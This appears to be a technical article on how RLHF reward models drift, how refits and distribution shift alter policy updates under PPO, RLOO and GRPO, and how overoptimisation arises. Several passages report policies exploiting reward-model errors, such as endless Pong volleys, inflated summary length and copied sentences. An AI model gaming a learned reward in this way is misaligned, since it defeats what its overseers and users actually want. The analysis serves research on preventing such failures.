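# Reward model drift and the stability of reinforcement learning from human feedback

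## The RLHF training loop and what can change in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models that can already predict text and follow instructions. People compare the model's answers and mark the better one, a second network learns to predict those choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers the second network scores highly. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as one part of a longer training sequence. For leading models in 2026, that sequence runs through many rounds.

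RLHF uses a reward model because human judgement is expensive. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained on 2 million sampled outputs with at most 60,000 human labels. The reward model predicted every other score, and the reliability of such predictions can change during a run.

### From comparisons to scores

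The language model being trained is the policy, π_θ, where θ are its parameters. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π_θ(y | x) to each possible output y. To collect preferences, developers sample two or more outputs for the same prompt and ask a person which is best. The preferred output is labeled y_w, and a rejected output is labeled y_l. The reward model, r_φ, is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit its parameters, φ, to the collected preferences.

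The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts φ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

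L(φ) = − E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ]

where E is the average over the labelled pairs. Only differences between scores enter the loss. If every output for a given prompt gained ten points, the loss would not move, so the labels leave the zero of the scale open and developers have to set it by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted theirs until human-written summaries averaged zero.

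### From scores to updates

The policy then trains to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here the average runs over prompts and over outputs sampled from the policy itself. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The weight β sets the price of moving. Put per output, each y earns

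R(x, y) = r_φ(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant to deter the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

Nobody can differentiate through the act of sampling text, so RLHF relies on the policy gradient, which needs only samples and their scores:

∇J(θ) = E[ ( R(x, y) − b(x) ) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

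The algorithm samples some outputs, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above a baseline b(x) while lowering the probability of the rest, each in proportion to its distance from the baseline. The baseline is roughly the typical score for that prompt, and subtracting it reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. The formula holds only if the outputs come from the current policy and R is the reward that the developers mean to maximise, and either condition can fail.

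Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in most early RLHF work, takes several gradient steps on each batch of outputs. It removes the incentive to move an output's probability beyond a set ratio of its value at sampling time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as a variant of PPO. GRPO drops the separate network that PPO uses to estimate the baseline and compares each output with a group of outputs for the same prompt.

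### Three schedules for the reward model

In the simplest schedule, developers fit the reward model's parameters φ once and keep them fixed while the policy's parameters θ change. The three-stage recipe of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which Lambert treats as canonical, follows this schedule.

Developers can also retrain in rounds, which is called iterated RLHF. The reward model stays frozen while the policy trains. People then compare outputs from the new policy, and developers refit the reward model before training the policy again. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining on all the data collected so far, though they acknowledge adjusting the procedure during the project. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes repeating the steps in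 sequence as the normal practice and running them simultaneously as the alternative.

In that alternative, the reward model updates throughout the run, so φ and θ change together. Ziegler and colleagues tried a version of this, fitting the reward model before the first policy update and refitting it 19 times during the run, each time with a newly initialized final layer and all the labels collected so far. They recommended working in rounds instead, because the interleaved system was hard to build and harder to debug, and they often noticed drops in label quality only after a run had finished.

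### The asynchronous design of 2017

Modern RLHF began with continuous updating. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Three processes ran at once, and none waited for the others. In the first, the policy acted and updated its parameters to maximise predicted reward. The second picked pairs of clips from that behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The third refitted the reward predictor to all the comparisons received so far and sent the new reward parameters to the first. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this independence from the human's pace a criterion for the work they cover, because they consider it key to practicality.

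The drawback was that the reward changed while the policy was being trained on it. Christiano and colleagues said this led them to prefer methods robust to changes in the reward. They chose policy-gradient methods, citing their earlier success on similar problems, and used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots. Both algorithms are on-policy, which should also help because each update uses only fresh behaviour scored by the current predictor. An algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience keeps using old scores unless someone recomputes them. The protection is partial, since the value network behind A2C's baseline has also learned from earlier rewards. The paper's ablations do not compare learning algorithms, so they do not test the preference for policy-gradient methods. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind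 of learning, gives the same rationale but uses PPO, which is also on-policy.

Several smaller choices in the 2017 design address the same problem. The design normalises the predicted rewards. It increases TRPO's bonus for random exploration, since a policy that has stopped exploring cannot respond when the reward changes. On Atari, it trains the predictor before the policy starts learning, to reduce the risk of the policy irreversibly learning bad behaviour from an untrained predictor. It also collects labels throughout training, fastest at the start and more slowly later. In a test that used only comparisons from the beginning of training, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and volleys went on indefinitely.

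### Four sources of unreliability

"The reward became unreliable" can describe quite different events. Suppose a team trains a model to summarise forum posts. Readers find a 30-word and a 50-word summary of the same post equally good, but the reward model adds 0.01 points per word, so the longer one scores 0.2 points higher. This error is slight, because under Bradley-Terry a 0.2-point gap predicts that readers will choose the longer summary 55% of the time instead of 50%.

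This bias toward length has appeared in a real reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with minimal edits. When the edit shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. The policies did learn to write longer summaries, but controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred them to human-written summaries by only about five percentage points. People still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time. The task's limit of 48 tokens (words or word fragments) probably helped keep the effect small.

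| Source | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model drift | φ, and with it the score of a given summary | The summary and the readers' wishes |
| Distribution shift | π_θ, and with it the summaries that need scoring | φ and the readers' wishes |
| Ageing labels | The readers' wishes | The stored labels, and φ if it was fitted to them |
| Policy lag | θ, since the policy wrote the summaries | The summaries in the batch and the scores already attached to them |

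Reward model drift can occur when a team refits its reward model on new labels. For example, a 50-word summary that scored 1.2 last week might now score 0.9. This may well be an improvement if the new labels have reduced the bonus for length. But anything computed from last week's scores, such as a baseline, is still on the old scale. Even if the model learns nothing new from the refit, its scores can shift, because the loss constrains only the differences between them.

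A frozen reward model always gives the same summary the same score, but its scores can still become less reliable as the policy changes. Suppose the policy starts by writing summaries of 30 to 50 words, a range that the human labels cover. Longer summaries score better, so the policy moves to 80 words and then 120. People haven't compared summaries of those lengths, so the reward model has to extrapolate. This change in the policy's outputs is called distribution shift. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) cites the growth in output length after RLHF as a reason to retrain the reward model on the policy's own outputs. If optimisation continues far enough, it leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the outputs falls.

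Preference labels can become outdated when people's preferences change. Readers who wanted 50 words at a desk may want 20 on a phone, but their earlier preferences remain in the dataset. Training itself can also change labellers' standards. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that the ratings drifted as labellers adjusted to the changing policy's samples. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because they don't require an absolute standard.

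Policy lag can distort an update even when the reward model scores every sample correctly. Large training systems often generate text on some machines and update the policy on others, so a batch of summaries may come from a policy several updates old. The policy gradient assumes samples from the current policy, which might write those summaries far more or far less often. PPO's probability ratio is meant to correct for modest gaps of this kind.

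The sources can occur together, and different checks tell them apart. Scoring the same stored summaries with the old and new reward models shows drift. The ratio of a summary's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it shows lag. Distribution shift and ageing labels are easier to confuse, since both lower the agreement between the reward model and fresh human judgements. Asking people to judge the old pairs again separates the two. If they still make the same choices, the outputs have changed rather than people's preferences.

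### Three meanings of stability

Like "unreliable", "stable" is ambiguous. An engineer may mean that the run does not collapse, so the loss stays finite and the model still writes varied, readable text. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, training failed in this sense, and their model produced strings of repeated words and exclamation marks. A theorist more often means that θ approaches a point and stays near it. Someone using the model cares whether the result is good by the target reward, meaning what the people giving feedback want.

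A run can avoid collapse and settle, and still be bad by the target reward. The objective J has a known optimum, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), among others, states in closed form:

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r_φ(x, y) / β )

The optimal policy's probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. If the summariser's reward model equals the target reward plus 0.01 points per word, the optimum becomes the correct policy multiplied by a further factor, exp(0.01 · length / β). The two equally good summaries differ by 20 words, so their scores differ by 0.2 points, which adds a factor of exp(0.2 / β) in favour of the longer one. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news articles, which makes the trained policy's preference for the longer summary, relative to the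 reference policy's, 7.4 times what it should be. At β = 0.03, their setting for Reddit posts, the factor is about 790.

The policy in such a run converges to the unique optimum of the wrong objective, so it does worse on the right one (the target reward minus the same KL penalty) than the policy the team wanted. Nothing looks wrong, because the reward model is frozen, the rollouts can be fresh, the gradient shrinks to zero and the text is fluent. A larger β would shrink both the distortion and the genuine improvement. An error is harmless only if it is equal for all summaries of a post, because it then cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Real runs usually stop short of the optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found after 2 million samples in a test with a known reward, but longer training closed most of the gap, so more training brings the policy closer to the wrong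 optimum.

The same team accidentally produced an extreme case when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the change also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. Because the instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model quickly learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

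Their summariser is a less clear-cut example. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, yet it copied whole sentences from the post in 71% of cases. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the labellers' choices were a poor guide to what people wanted from a summary. Judged by the labels alone, this run was stable in every sense. Stiennon and colleagues, working on the same task a year later, put much of their effort into the labelling. They gave labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

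## How a change in the reward model alters the policy update

Suppose a team refits its reward model halfway through a run, changing the score of answer y to prompt x from r(x, y) to r(x, y) + Δ(x, y). Even with the same policy and prompts, the next update may point in a different direction. The size of Δ is a poor predictor of how much the update will change. Adding 5 points to every answer's score can leave the expected update unchanged, while a change of 0.1 can reverse it.

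### The change in the gradient

The KL penalty does not depend on the reward model, so the policy gradient changes by

δg = E[ Δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The second factor is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make y more probable. Statisticians call it the score function, a name unrelated to the reward model's scores. Its average over the policy's outputs for a prompt is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one:

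Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Subtracting from Δ anything that depends only on the prompt therefore makes no difference to δg. The useful thing to subtract is Δ̄(x), the mean of Δ over the policy's outputs for that prompt:

δg = E[ ( Δ(x, y) − Δ̄(x) ) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the change for each prompt:

‖δg(x)‖ ≤ sd(Δ | x) · √( E‖∇ log π_θ(y | x)‖² )

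Here sd(Δ | x) is the standard deviation of Δ across the policy's outputs for x. The other factor is the root-mean-square length of the score function, which depends only on the policy. If the reward for every answer to a prompt changes by the same amount, the standard deviation is zero and the expected update does not change.

The smallest case has two answers, A and B, and a policy with one parameter, the log-odds of A over B. If the policy gives each answer 50%, the score function is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With rewards of 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, the gradient is 0.025 towards A. If refitting the reward model swaps these rewards, Δ is −0.1 for A and +0.1 for B. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so the bound on the change in the gradient is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The gradient changes by exactly that much, so the policy now moves towards B as fast as it was moving towards A.

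### How far the optimum moves

The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ), so the effect of Δ on it has a closed form too:

log π_new(y | x) − log π_old(y | x) = Δ(x, y)/β − log E_old[ exp( Δ(x, y′)/β ) ]

E_old is the average over answers y′ drawn from the old optimal policy, and the logarithm of that average is the correction that makes the new probabilities sum to one. If no score changes by more than ε, both terms on the right lie between −ε/β and +ε/β, so no log-probability can change by more than 2ε/β.

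If the same two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, scores of 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B give A a probability of about 73% and B about 27%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, while doubling both scores changes them to about 88% and 12%. Exchanging the original scores reverses the original probabilities, which changes each log-probability by 1, half of what the bound allows. The bound is nearly exact when the score of one rare answer rises by ε and the scores of all the others fall by ε.

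*The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives an upper limit on the total probability that can move between answers when the objective includes a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. If each whole answer counts as a single choice, the limit is ε/(2β). For the exchange, this limit is 50 percentage points, and about 46 move. A smaller β raises the limit. The paper also proves that without a penalty or bonus, when two answers tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimum entirely from one to the other.

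A refit of the reward model can also change the optimal policy a lot while barely changing the gradient. Suppose the reference policy gives some answer a probability of one in a million, all other answers have equal scores, and the refit puts the rare answer 2 points ahead. Under the reference policy, the standard deviation of Δ is only 0.002, and a batch of 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of containing the answer. But with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability of 99.8%, because exp(2/0.1) is about 485 million. The gradient bound applies only to the next step from the current policy, so it doesn't limit where a long run ends up.

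### A constant for each prompt

Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant offset c(x) undetermined for each prompt x, so two reward models refit on the same labels could differ by any such offset. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that reward functions that differ only in this way share the same optimal policy. The offset could still disturb training before the policy reaches that optimum, depending on how the algorithm computes its baseline.

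REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is the simplest case. As Lambert describes it, the algorithm samples several outputs per prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each one. A constant added to every score raises the baseline by the same amount, so it cancels. It also cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. The constant cancels only if the same reward model scores the whole group. If the old model scored A at 1.0 and the new one scored B at 5.9, an otherwise harmless shift would make B appear 4.9 points better than A.

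PPO's baseline comes from a value network trained to predict scores. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that PPO can make different updates for two reward functions that differ only by a per-prompt constant, even from the same starting point and on the same batch. If the reward model shifts by such a constant, the value network still predicts the old scores, so PPO updates the policy as if the answers had become better or worse.

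If PPO credited whole answers, a shift in reward would mainly add noise to the gradient estimate. In the two-answer case with an accurate baseline of 0.95, either answer gives the same estimate, 0.025. If both rewards rise by 5 and the baseline stays the same, A gives 2.525 and B gives −2.475. The average is still 0.025, but it would take about 10,000 samples to reduce the random error to the size of the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that omitting a per-prompt normalising term does not affect the optimum but can give the gradient high variance, and that a learned value function can be hard to optimise.

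PPO can add bias because it credits individual tokens. The value network predicts the final score after each token, and the change in the prediction is that token's contribution. PPO's usual method, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the contributions from the current token to the end of the answer, shrinking each by a factor λ per token of distance. With λ = 1, the unexpected 5 points reach every token equally and cancel on average. With λ = 0, they go entirely to the token that ends the answer, so stopping looks 5 points better than continuing. With values in between, choices that bring the end closer still get more credit. An upward shift therefore favours short answers until the value network has learned the new scores, and a downward shift favours long ones. Clipping can also add bias. When every advantage is positive, clipping excludes answers whose probability has already risen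 past the limit, and the remaining answers' contributions to the update no longer cancel.

Wu and colleagues compute the gradient from the difference in score between two outputs for the same prompt, which removes the need for a value network. When GPT-4 judged answers to helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, their algorithm beat PPO 57.0% of the time. This is weak evidence about reward shifts, because the reward model stayed fixed throughout the comparison and the algorithm also differs from PPO in updating on whole answers instead of tokens.

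### A change of scale

If a refit multiplies every score by k, the objective becomes

k · E[r] − β · KL = k · ( E[r] − (β/k) · KL )

If the new reward model multiplies every score by k, the optimal policy is the one the old reward model would have produced with a penalty weight of β/k. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty weight, which is why the probability of A rose from 73% to 88%.

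Unlike the per-prompt constant, the reward scale affects the Bradley-Terry model's predictions, because a wider gap between two responses' rewards predicts a more lopsided choice. A refit may widen the gap because the data support a stronger preference, or only because the new model is more confident. In the second case, a team that keeps β fixed has unintentionally weakened the KL penalty relative to the reward.

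With a leave-one-out baseline, the reward's part of the gradient grows by k while the penalty's part stays the same, which is exactly the change in the objective. An old value network V adds a second effect, because

k · r − V = k · (r − V) + (k − 1) · V

The last term is a per-prompt shift and has the problems already described. In the example, the doubled scores are 2.0 and 1.8, but the old prediction is 0.95, so both answers look much better than expected.

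GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor k, so a change of scale affects neither the update nor the meaning of β. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) notes that the cancellation is exact only if no small constant is added to the denominator. This is an advantage of GRPO for a team whose reward model changes scale at every refit.

### A change of order

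When refitting the reward model reverses which of two answers scores higher, a leave-one-out baseline leaves that reversal intact in the policy update. This is right for an optimiser because the reversal may correct an earlier mistake, but it may also be a new error, and no baseline can distinguish the two.

The old value network can delay the reversal. Exchanging the scores of A and B leaves their average at 0.95, so the prediction at the start of the answer is still right, but the predictions partway through are wrong. Suppose the first token decides between A and B. When A's first token appears, the old network raises its prediction from 0.95 to 1.0, a contribution of +0.05. The final score turns out to be 0.9, a surprise of −0.1 that arrives n tokens later. The first token's advantage is then

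0.05 − 0.1 · λⁿ

At λ = 0.95, a common setting, this is positive whenever n is 14 or more, so for all but very short answers, PPO keeps pushing the decisive token towards A after the reward model has switched to B. The error shrinks as PPO refits the value network on new batches.

Smaller changes in the reward model can reverse the update for some answers but not others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how far the reward model's parameters can move before an answer's advantage changes sign. The paper gives an exact formula for group-mean baselines without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division, it approximates this distance as the size of the advantage divided by the length of its gradient with respect to those parameters. Answers with rewards close to the group's average are generally the first to flip. With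 a plain group mean, these flips have little effect on the update because the advantages are small.

### Small differences under GRPO

GRPO can greatly amplify those small differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group's mean is equivalent to using the leave-one-out baseline, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the objective.

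With two answers, the division gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between their scores. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive the policies at which GRPO without clipping would stop changing, and find that these policies do not follow the exp(r/β) form. For the two-answer example with β = 0.1 and groups of two, their conditions give A a probability of about 95%, compared with 73% under exp(r/β). A's probability is also about 95% when the scores are 1.0 and 0.999, although exp(r/β) would give 50.2%. Swapping those two scores changes each by only 0.001 but moves A from 95% to 5%, so the 2ε/β limit does not hold for GRPO.

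Experiments with trained models support this kind of analysis. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a bonus for diversity. The division moved the predicted resting point by up to 0.19, and policies with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

Larger groups do not remove the problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers eight outputs, seven with equal rewards and one with a very slightly higher reward. The highest-scoring output gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if one answer had been entirely right and seven entirely wrong. If the small difference comes from noise, it affects the update as strongly as a real difference between right and wrong answers would. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate that, for a given amount of noise, is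 inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

A refit that slightly changes the scores of nearly equal answers is close to harmless under RLOO but potentially serious under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Testing this directly would mean changing the reward model during a run, but most of the available experiments keep the reward model fixed and compare training with and without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of outputs with a Bradley-Terry style reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to "illusory advantage", where the division magnifies trivial score differences between similar images. *Uncalibrated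 Reasoning* (2025) finds that when models forecast uncertain outcomes, the division favours overconfident predictions, and more strongly as the policy becomes overconfident.

Removing the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, 76.33% of outputs had the correct format with the division and 0% without it, although accuracy was nearly the same (30.18% with, 29.26% without). A format check has little of the noise of a learned preference score, so this result is compatible with the case against dividing noisy scores, but it shows that removing the division is not safe for every reward.

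### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Setting Δ = r in the bound on δg shows that the reward's entire contribution to the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward scores times the length of the score function. If a reward model gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce, this contribution is close to zero, even if the model ranks those answers perfectly.

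*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low reward variance can slow training. Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own outputs for a prompt. For a policy that follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance at the start. Cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the target reward.

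Two further theorems, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, show that accuracy alone does not make a reward model effective for training. Training with a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can take arbitrarily long to improve the target reward, while training with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores a good output far above all others, however badly it ranks the rest. Because reward variance depends on which outputs the policy tends to produce, the better reward model for one policy can be the worse one for another.

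Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset, and made a sixth by squeezing the gold model's scores closer together without changing any rankings. They put all the rewards on a common scale. The sixth model had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.111. The five trained models correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs, and their reward variances ranged from 0.314 to 0.630.

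The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one epoch, the increase in the gold score had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940. These correlations come from six reward models, one of them built to be slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold generally. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold score more than training on the gold score directly, because the gold model's variance was only 0.256. With longer training, gains from a learned model levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

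High variance did not make up for inaccuracy either. In a second set of experiments with publicly available reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. It did not produce the largest gains in the gold score because it was inaccurate.

A refitted reward model can rank held-out pairs better than the old one and still slow training down, if it separates the current policy's answers less. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the scores to restore their variance did not change this pattern. When the true gradient is small, noise can dominate an estimate made from samples, and multiplying the rewards amplifies both the gradient and the noise. They suggest sampling more outputs per prompt or training the reward model to leave wider margins between answers, but leave open how best to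 raise reward variance.

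## Why a fixed reward model becomes less accurate during training

Freezing the reward model avoids the effects of refitting, but it does not prevent distribution shift. Training moves the policy towards the answers that the reward model scores highest, including those it scores too highly, so its average error on the policy's current answers can grow even though its parameters φ never change.

### How optimisation finds the errors

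Let r*(x, y) be the target reward and e(x, y) = r_φ(x, y) − r*(x, y) the reward model's error. Early in training, these errors do little harm. The reward model learned human preferences from comparisons of the starting policy's answers, so its overestimates and underestimates on similar answers roughly balance.

Optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good, because both score highly and the score alone does not separate them. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and the reward model's error, and that across the starting policy's answers these are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If someone samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 2.5 points above the mean, with 1.25 of those points coming from quality and the rest from error.

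This kind of selection exaggerates progress but does not reverse it, because the chosen answer is still better than average. The target reward falls only when optimisation reaches answers where a higher score goes with lower quality. In the summariser example, the reward model adds 0.01 points per word. Suppose that each word past 50 lowers the target reward by 0.02 points. An 80-word summary then scores 0.4 points higher than a 40-word one, but its target reward is 0.6 points lower, which is an error of 1.0. At 120 words, the score is 0.8 points higher and the target reward 1.4 points lower, so the error grows to 2.2.

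The closed-form optimum gives a general version of this. Write s = 1/β, so that a larger s means stronger optimisation. For a single prompt, the averages under the optimal policy change with s as follows:

d E[r_φ] / ds = Var( r_φ )

d E[r*] / ds = Cov( r_φ, r* )

The reward model's score never falls as optimisation gets stronger, because its rate of increase is given by a variance, which is never negative. The target reward rises only while it has a positive covariance with the reward model's score on the outputs that the policy currently produces. Labels from the start of training are evidence about the covariance at that stage. Overoptimisation begins when the covariance turns negative, which can't be detected from the reward model's score alone.

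### Frozen reward models in Atari games

The Pong player that kept volleys going indefinitely had learned from comparisons collected only at the start of training. Christiano and colleagues concluded that collecting feedback throughout training stops a policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

That experiment leaves open whether the early labels were too poor to train a good reward model. In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from completed runs, in which people had given feedback throughout, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In some games, the new agent earned more and more reward from the frozen model, but its game score did not rise. A reward model that has worked well for one policy can therefore fail for the next, because the new policy may try behaviour that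 the labellers never saw from the first.

### The gold-model experiments

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because they would have to judge the policy's outputs repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels pairs of outputs, and a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those labels. The policy then trains only on the proxy's scores, while the gold model's scores serve as the measure of the outputs' true quality.

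They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, and fitted a curve to each of two methods:

Reinforcement learning: d · ( a − b · log d )

Best-of-n sampling: d · ( a − b · d )

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and returns the one that the proxy reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. The coefficients a and b differ between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and they vary smoothly with the size of the proxy.

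With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, a − b − b · log d, is zero. The peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The gold score is 1.8 there and falls to about 1.3 by d = 8. It reaches zero near d = 12.2, or 148 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training.

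The position of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from 20 nats to about 106, so a team that misestimates b slightly may stop training far too early or far too late. The curve is also only a fit to data, and it cannot be exactly right near the start of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Later work supports the rise and fall better than it supports the formula. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the pattern qualitatively in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using public models: a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model of 7 billion. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human labellers disagree. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues report the same rise and fall in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for a policy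 trained with GRPO on an ordinary reward model, but they measure quality with an AI judge and plot it by epoch instead of by KL divergence.

The gold model is also a learned network, so these experiments show how a small model fails to imitate a larger one of a similar kind. Errors that both models share would not appear in the gold score.

### Why more labels of the same kind may not help

Larger proxies and datasets reduced overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments but did not remove it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why even unlimited labels might not be enough. They treat the problem as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule connecting them to labels stays the same.

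With unlimited labels, covariate shift is a problem only when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of φ matches the target reward exactly. If some setting did match, labels on the starting policy's outputs would eventually lead to it, because a language model gives every possible output some probability, however small. When no setting matches, training finds the one that fits best, and which one fits best depends on the outputs used for training.

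Suppose a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word, and readers like extra words up to 60 but dislike them beyond that. The model would learn a positive amount per word from labels on summaries of 30 to 50 words, and a negative amount from labels on summaries of 80 to 120 words. Each amount is the best fit to its own data, so a million more labels on short summaries would only make the estimate of the positive amount more precise.

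In general, let φ_0 be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the starting policy, and φ_i the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy π_i. Then, by definition,

L_i( φ_0 ) ≥ L_i( φ_i )

where L_i is the expected loss on the current policy's pairs. As labels from the starting policy accumulate, the fitted reward model approaches φ_0 when training needs φ_i. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, because it settles on the wrong value however much data arrives. The policy gradient computed from it is generally inconsistent as well, so RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training.

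The inequality does not give the size of the loss. In related theoretical work cited by Ackermann and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues (2025) show that under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can still produce a policy far worse than the best available.

### Reweighting the old labels

New human comparisons of the current policy's outputs would address the problem directly, but they are slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons and give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

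w = [ π_i(y_w | x) · π_i(y_l | x) ] / [ π_0(y_w | x) · π_0(y_l | x) ]

where π_0 is the starting policy. This is an importance weight, a ratio that also appears in corrections for old rollouts. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy, so with enough data the retrained model approaches φ_i.

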